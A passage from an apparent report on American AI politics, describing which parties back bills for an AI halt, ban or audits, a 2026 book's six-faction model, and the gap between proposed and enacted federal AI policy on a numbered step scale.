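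In Congress, only Democrats and one independent have sponsored the bills for a halt or a ban, while audits have support from both parties. Republican leaders are nearly alone in defending step 1, and many of their party's senators, governors and voters have refused to follow them. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) therefore divides American AI politics into six factions instead of two parties, and separates the "Tech Right", which funded the industry's super PACs, from the "MAGA Populists".

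The largest difference is between what politicians propose and what they enact, and it grew from one step to five. In October 2023, members of Congress were proposing at most a licensing agency (step 4), and Biden's order had put federal policy at step 3. By early December 2026, some members were proposing step 7, but the federal government's written policy was only at step 2.
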